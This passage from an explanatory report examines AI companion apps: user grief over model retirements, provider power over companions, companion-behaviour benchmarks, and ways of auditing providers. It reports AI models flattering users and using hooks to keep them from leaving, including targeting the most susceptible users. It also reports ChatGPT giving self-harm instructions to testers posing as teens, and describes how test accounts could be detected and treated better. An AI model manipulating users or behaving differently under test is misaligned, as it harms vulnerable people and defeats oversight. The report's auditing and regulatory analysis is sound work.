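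Lai summarises a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks of how users reacted when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Some who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it on another service. Others felt it was tied to the app and mourned it as dead.

Users of a general-purpose chatbot reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users objected to having no choice, and posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to contain protests based on rights. Lai concludes that how a company makes a change can matter as much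 as the result.

During GPT-5's launch, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, but their control over it remained limited. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that, by late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also argued about whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the changes reasonably.

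Neither study shows how common serious distress was. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, people may exaggerate their feelings in public, and those who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. The studies also didn't measure anyone's mental health before and after the change.

Users' grief does not prove that a company was wrong to make a change. OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If protests could always reverse a withdrawal, the companions that created the most dependence would be the hardest to fix.

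### Unilateral relationship revision power

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the moral problem begins before anything is withdrawn. Unilateral relationship revision power is a provider's ability to change a companion's behavior while standing outside the relationship, where the user can't hold the provider to account as they would a friend. You can ask a friend why they have turned cold, and they have to answer to you or damage the friendship. When a companion turns cold after an update, the company that changed it is not part of the conversation.

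Lange compares this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's heart. Even if Roxane knew this, she would still be speaking to Christian, and she couldn't hold him responsible for Cyrano's words. Telling users that a company controls their companion therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Having this power isn't enough to make a provider's conduct wrong, since novelists have it over their characters. Lange's argument needs two more steps:

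- Someone who deliberately leads another person to rely on them takes on obligations, even without making a promise. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape them by pointing to a disclaimer.
- It is also wrong to create expectations that an arrangement cannot support. A companion with a name, a memory and a caring manner invites the user to expect commitment, but nobody inside the conversation is bound by what it says. If it changes, nobody there can apologise or make amends.

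Lange calls such designs *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a serious reason against them, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. The benefits to a lonely user, for example, might outweigh it.

The most doubtful step is the claim that a companion's design creates these expectations even in people who know it is a machine. Someone who treats the relationship as fiction, as Ayrin does with Leo, may expect no more loyalty from it than from a television series that could be cancelled. Lange replies that months of personal attention lead people to expect continuity whatever they believe about the machine. The reaction to Replika's update supports this for only some users. Lange's argument also implies that a provider can do wrong without making a harmful change, which would be hard to write into law.

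The practical proposals are easier to accept. A companion should not make promises that its provider won't honor, such as "I'll always be here for you". Users should get advance notice of updates that alter a companion's personality, and a period to opt out. Independent reviewers should examine changes that affect established relationships, and companies should keep their commercial interests separate from decisions about those changes. Companies should also face restrictions on making money from intimate disclosures. When a service closes, users should get help with the transition and a copy of their history that they can take elsewhere.

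Lange would apply a weaker version of these obligations to general-purpose chatbots. A provider that can foresee people using its chatbot as a companion would have to steer them away from doing so or accept responsibility for allowing it.

China's Interim Measures already include parts of this. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must announce a closure in advance where possible and let users copy their chat histories. Providers must also submit a safety assessment to the authorities when new technology significantly changes the service. But they carry out the assessment themselves, and the law firm's summary includes no requirement to consider how an update would affect people who are already attached.

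Notice and opt-outs can conflict with a duty of care. If a companion starts encouraging self-harm, its provider should change it the same day and not let users keep the old version. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, and a long notice period would only have prolonged the problem. An independent reviewer could distinguish such urgent repairs from commercial decisions, such as retiring a model because it is expensive to run. Commercial decisions can usually wait a few months.

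A company that has run out of money can't pay for a long wind-down, and Character.AI could end up in that position if its bankruptcy sale falls through. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance that would keep a discontinued companion running, or contracts that oblige a company to release its code. Lange notes that no company can revise a companion that users host and control themselves. Releasing the code would therefore protect users from a company changing or withdrawing their companion, but nobody could then repair it remotely if it became dangerous.

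### A careful exit for one user

Suppose the 40-year-old who began by practising Spanish now talks to his companion for three hours a day, including one after midnight. If the provider suddenly introduced a one-hour daily cap and a lock from midnight to 6 a.m., he would lose two-thirds of his time with the companion, including the late-night hour when he relies on it most.

A careful provider would write to him at least four weeks ahead, explaining what will change, why, and what will stay the same. The company should send the message in its own name and outside the chat, because he might feel that he was abandoning the companion if it delivered the news itself. The company should also use the message to ask him what he would find hardest to lose, which in his case is the conversations at night.

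The provider could then reduce his allowance by 20 minutes a week:

(180 − 60) ÷ 20 = 6 weeks

It would cut the first hour from the daytime and leave the nights unchanged until the second half of the schedule. By then he should have had time to find something else that helps when he can't sleep, and to see a doctor if the insomnia persists. For the Spanish, the provider could suggest a conversation class, where he would also meet people.

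The companion should warn the user ten minutes before each session ends, then say a plain goodbye without claiming that it will miss them. The provider should not sell extra minutes, because doing so gives it a reason to make the last minutes as gripping as possible. The cut-off should never fall in the middle of a crisis. If the user mentions suicide, the service should stop the timer and help them reach a person, at any hour.

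He is an adult, so he should also be able to refuse the cap, perhaps after a day's delay. He couldn't refuse if the provider were closing the service altogether, but the provider should then give him a copy of his conversations, refund the unused part of his subscription and let him choose how the story ends.

Six weeks is a guess, because there seems to be no research comparing gradual and sudden limits on companions. Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days from announcement to exclusion, and it could have learned a lot by reducing the allowance faster for some of them than for others. For the 40-year-old, the provider should pause the reductions if he gets worse. A few weeks after the last reduction, it should ask how he is sleeping, whether he is seeing other people, and whether he has started using another chatbot at night. If he has switched to another chatbot, the cap will look successful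 in the provider's records even though he is just as dependent on the new one, which may be less careful with him.

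## How could anyone check that a provider complies?

A provider's records can make a failed safeguard look successful, and outsiders usually have no other evidence. Conversations with a companion are private, and Goutbeek points out that a companion may behave well with one user and badly with another, or plead with users only in some languages. Dependence builds up over months, so a short test can miss it. The provider can also change the model at any time, so test results may describe a version that is no longer in use.

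Even with full access, checkers have to agree about what they see. The percentage of replies they agree on overstates their consistency, because they can agree by chance. Two checkers who each flag one reply in ten at random will agree on 82% of replies, mostly because both leave most replies unflagged. Researchers therefore report kappa, which is 0 when checkers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

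Agreement, as measured by kappa, depends heavily on the behaviour being judged. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), two people judged 150 chatbot replies, about a third of which followed a script containing a dark pattern. Each person's judgements matched the script about 95% of the time, a kappa of 0.88. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three people judged 24 outputs from a test of creative work with AI. Their kappa was 0.63 for "tone policing" but only 0.11 for sycophancy, because they often noticed flattery but disagreed about how much was too much. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators examining data brokers' websites reached a kappa of about 0.52. A rule against keeping users from leaving should therefore be much easier to check than New York's ban on flattery.

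### Benchmarks for companion behaviour

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers can run on many models. It usually produces thousands of replies, so another language model scores them.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six dark patterns. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how four models answer people who treat them as companions. Two later tests are more realistic. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who grows steadily more attached. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten to make bad replies more likely.

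| Benchmark by | Test material | What the judge scores | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | 660 single messages | Whether the reply contains a dark pattern, such as posing as a friend to retain the user | Three language models | Kappa with human raters of 0.62 to 0.72 for user retention and 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy |
| Kaffee and colleagues | 368 single messages, based on Reddit posts | How strongly the reply encourages companionship or sets boundaries | One language model | Only one judge |
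| Singh and colleagues | 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges | Seven signals from 0 to 3, such as agreeing to replace human friends | Two language models | Rank correlation of 0.80 overall, but 0.47 on average within a single model's conversations |
| Huang and colleagues | 969 opening messages and 229 longer conversations | Whether the reply breaks any of nine design rules, including one against hooks that prolong the chat | One language model, checked against two others | Kappa with human raters of 0.71 |

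The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. On the DarkBench measure of user retention, GPT-4o flagged 77% of replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 49% of the same replies. Singh and colleagues also used two judges, one of which gave the best possible score to 52% of replies and the other to 9%. By the first judge's scores, six of the eight models became significantly more accommodating when the user pressed them in every way at once. By the second judge's scores, four did. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, which would normally count as good agreement, but they led to different conclusions on 10 of 24 narrower comparisons.

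But the judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order. A regulator could therefore use such scores to compare providers, but a legal limit such as "no more than 0.5" would be stricter or looser depending on the judge. The INTIMA scores may be more reliable than one would expect from a single judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's measures with three judges, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with 22% if they had rated at random.

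All four 2025 models tested in INTIMA encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 often resisted when users treated it as a partner, but it set few boundaries with users who disclosed a vulnerability.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. Singh and colleagues tested free models available in April 2026, using a scale on which lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.14 out of 3, and an older, fast version of Grok scored highest, at 0.99. Huang and colleagues tested later models and found that Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 3, which is 19 months older than Grok 4.7, broke them in 67.3%, more than any other model. The two teams used different versions and methods, so their results don't conflict. But a parent who used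 a spring ranking to choose a chatbot in the autumn could have been relying on badly outdated results.

Even Grok 4.7 failed 53% of the checks on the rule that a chatbot must make clear it is an AI when a user seems to treat it as a real person. This may matter less than it sounds, since most users know they are talking to an AI. Huang and colleagues say that breaking a rule indicates behaviour linked to risk but does not demonstrate harm.

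All four teams tested underlying models or general-purpose assistants rather than dedicated companion apps, so their tests did not include a companion app's private instructions, stored memories or notifications. Singh and colleagues also looked only at how models respond to a user's advances, so their scores would not show whether a companion starts pleading with users unprompted.

### Why short tests miss slow effects

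If the 40-year-old who began with Spanish practice sends his companion 30 messages a night, he sends nearly 11,000 a year, and a 12-exchange test covers about 0.1% of that. In one trial run of 36 exchanges, Singh and colleagues saw Grok call the user "my beloved" and support the user's choice to live entirely for Grok. One run proves little, but other tests had similar results. Goutbeek describes researchers who posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to explain how to self-harm within two minutes. After 65 minutes, it wrote a full suicide plan and note.

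Longer tests would still miss some dependence, because it doesn't always show in the messages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* defines teenagers' dependence partly by what became less important to them than the companion. A chat log can't show that someone turned down dinner with a friend. To learn that, researchers would have to follow consenting users for months and ask them about the rest of their lives.

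Testers may also pick the wrong users to imitate. If a companion manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of users, as the models did in the experiments by Williams and Carroll, an auditor who invented 20 users at random would have a 67% chance of including none of them:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

With 150 invented users, the chance would fall to about 5%.

### What OpenAI reports about emotional reliance

OpenAI can study real users over time, and it has published more about emotional reliance than most providers. In October 2025, it described the problem as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. (This is separate from its estimate for suicidal users, which happens to be the same share.)

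OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. Its automated grader judged 97% of replies from an updated GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 50% from the previous version. Clinicians who rated the company's replies on mental health topics agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 97% score is more precise than the clinical judgment it is based on.

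According to Fraser and colleagues, ChatGPT automatically moves users to a less emotive model when it detects severe distress, and it can notify parents who have set up controls if their child is in acute distress. OpenAI has also proposed contacting emergency services when it can't reach a parent. The company admits that it struggles to detect distress reliably.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the conversations, built the grader and published the score. The 0.15% figure includes only people flagged by its detection system. If the system flagged one in three dependent users, the true number would be 3.6 million. OpenAI's 2025 figures also describe models it has since replaced. Outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT reroutes people or whether rerouting helps them. OpenAI could publish the share of flagged users who still show the same signs a month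 later, and let an independent team check a sample.

### Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising that it would alert parents to dangerous chats and behave less like a friend. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

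Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that the teen version of ChatGPT failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense treats as red lines. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play. It had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong conversations, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in a crisis.

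OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. This may be true, for example if the alerts depend on a longer history than a new account has. But most parents would expect an alert when a child mentions suicide on the first day, and OpenAI could answer the criticism with figures on how many alerts it sends and how many cases it misses. The most useful part of the assessment is the comparison before and after the launch, because it can show whether the new mode changed anything. According to the institute, some protections got worse after the launch.

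### Who could demand the evidence

A watchdog can test a product from outside, but only a regulator can compel a company to hand over records. Australia's code goes furthest in requiring companies to document and report their compliance. According to Fraser and colleagues, suitably qualified staff must write a risk assessment that considers users' ages and their likely exposure to pornography or self-harm material. High-risk services must check ages, while medium-risk ones can either check ages or reduce the risk. Providers must also accept complaints, refer appropriate ones to the eSafety Commissioner and report on compliance every year.

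Complaints may reveal slow harms that short tests miss, although people who are happy with their dependence will rarely complain. The assessment's focus on harmful content leaves a bigger gap, because a companion that pleads with its users every night could pass. The code allows the commissioner to issue guidance on harmful relationships, which could narrow this gap.

California's SB 243 requires providers to publish their protocol for suicidal conversations and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count is hard to interpret because a provider with 10,000 referrals may have many suicidal users, or it may show a hotline number to anyone who writes "I'm dying of boredom". A more useful measure would be the share of a random sample of suicidal messages that received a suitable reply.

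China's safety assessments suit products that change often, because a significant technical change triggers a new assessment. But since providers assess themselves, officials learn little unless they repeat some of the tests.

Goutbeek proposes public ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and awards them stars. It cannot ban a car, but buyers and insurers pay attention. After the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. A similar body could rate companions on how they handle crises, flattery and goodbyes, including in long sessions and in different languages. It could be part of the EU's AI Office or an independent non-profit, or a few governments could simply start testing. Goutbeek also wants a law to stop providers from obstructing testers, who currently rely on commercial access that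 a company can withdraw.

The comparison with car safety ratings has limits. A companion may change the week after it is tested, whereas a car's structure stays the same. Car ratings also predict injuries on the road: five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Nobody has yet shown that people who use a companion with a good benchmark score end up less dependent, so early ratings would measure how a companion behaves, not how safe it is. Some users may also want a clingy companion, even if it gets only one star. Ratings would still give parents better information than the provider's advertising.

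Giving researchers access could help establish whether the ratings mean anything. EU law lets researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but a standalone chatbot doesn't clearly count as one. In April 2026, the European Commission was considering whether to bring ChatGPT's search feature under similar rules, which would still leave out the ordinary conversations where companionship happens. Another obstacle, Goutbeek notes, is that studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would require classifying it as a medical device, though the same patients can already use it freely at home.

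### A sample evidence file for "do not obstruct exit"

The duty to let users leave is one of the easiest to check, because a breach is visible within seconds. A provider could prove compliance with the following evidence (the passing marks are illustrative).

| Evidence | Passing mark | How a provider could game it | How an auditor could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to 300 randomly chosen goodbyes in each group of users | No reply obstructs the exit | Count only obvious phrases such as "goodbye" | Search the logs for "ttyl", "bed now" and other farewells |
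| An experiment in which a random 1% of goodbyes receive a neutral reply written by the regulator | The companion's usual replies add no more than 5 seconds on average | Use hooks only on the most susceptible users | Compare the longest delays as well as the averages |
| A record of notifications after each exit | None for eight hours, unless the user asked for them | Plead just before the user is likely to leave | Check whether needy messages cluster late in sessions |
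| Instructions, training rewards and results of live tests | The company chose no version because it delayed exits | Keep the reasons out of writing | Test whether the reward model prefers a clingy goodbye to a plain one |
| Test accounts that auditors have used daily for six months | Results match the live logs | Recognise the accounts and treat them better | Vary the accounts and keep them secret |

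The groups should include new users, people who have used the companion for over six months, minors and speakers of each major language. If 300 random goodbyes contain no obstruction, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate in that group is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such goodbyes. The wellness app Flourish showed no obstruction in 200 goodbyes, which by the same reasoning is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Auditors would need to see only the goodbye, a few messages before it and the reply, which exposes much less of a user's private life than a full transcript.

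The experiment matters because it would detect the "one more thing" hook even if every rater thought the wording was harmless. If the time people stay after a goodbye has a standard deviation of 60 seconds, reliably detecting a 5-second difference would take about 2,300 neutral replies. A service with a million users who each say goodbye once a week would collect that many in two days, so it could repeat the experiment after every major update.

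An average can still hide targeting. If the hook adds 82 seconds, as it did in the farewell experiments, and the company uses it on only 2% of users, the average rises by just 1.6 seconds:

0.02 × 82 = 1.64

The company would pass the audit while obstructing the users it had found easiest to keep. The auditor should therefore also compare how many users in each arm stayed for more than a minute.

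A provider could give test accounts special treatment, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A provider could also train its model on the test questions, which Huang and colleagues guard against by keeping their longer conversations secret. Live logs are harder to fake, but a provider could delete them quickly and cite privacy, so a regulator would have to set a minimum period for keeping the sample.

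The duty also needs an exception for emergencies. If someone who has been describing suicidal thoughts writes "goodbye", a companion should do more than say goodbye back. A provider could abuse the exception by classifying ordinary goodbyes as emergencies, so auditors should also read a sample of the conversations classified that way.
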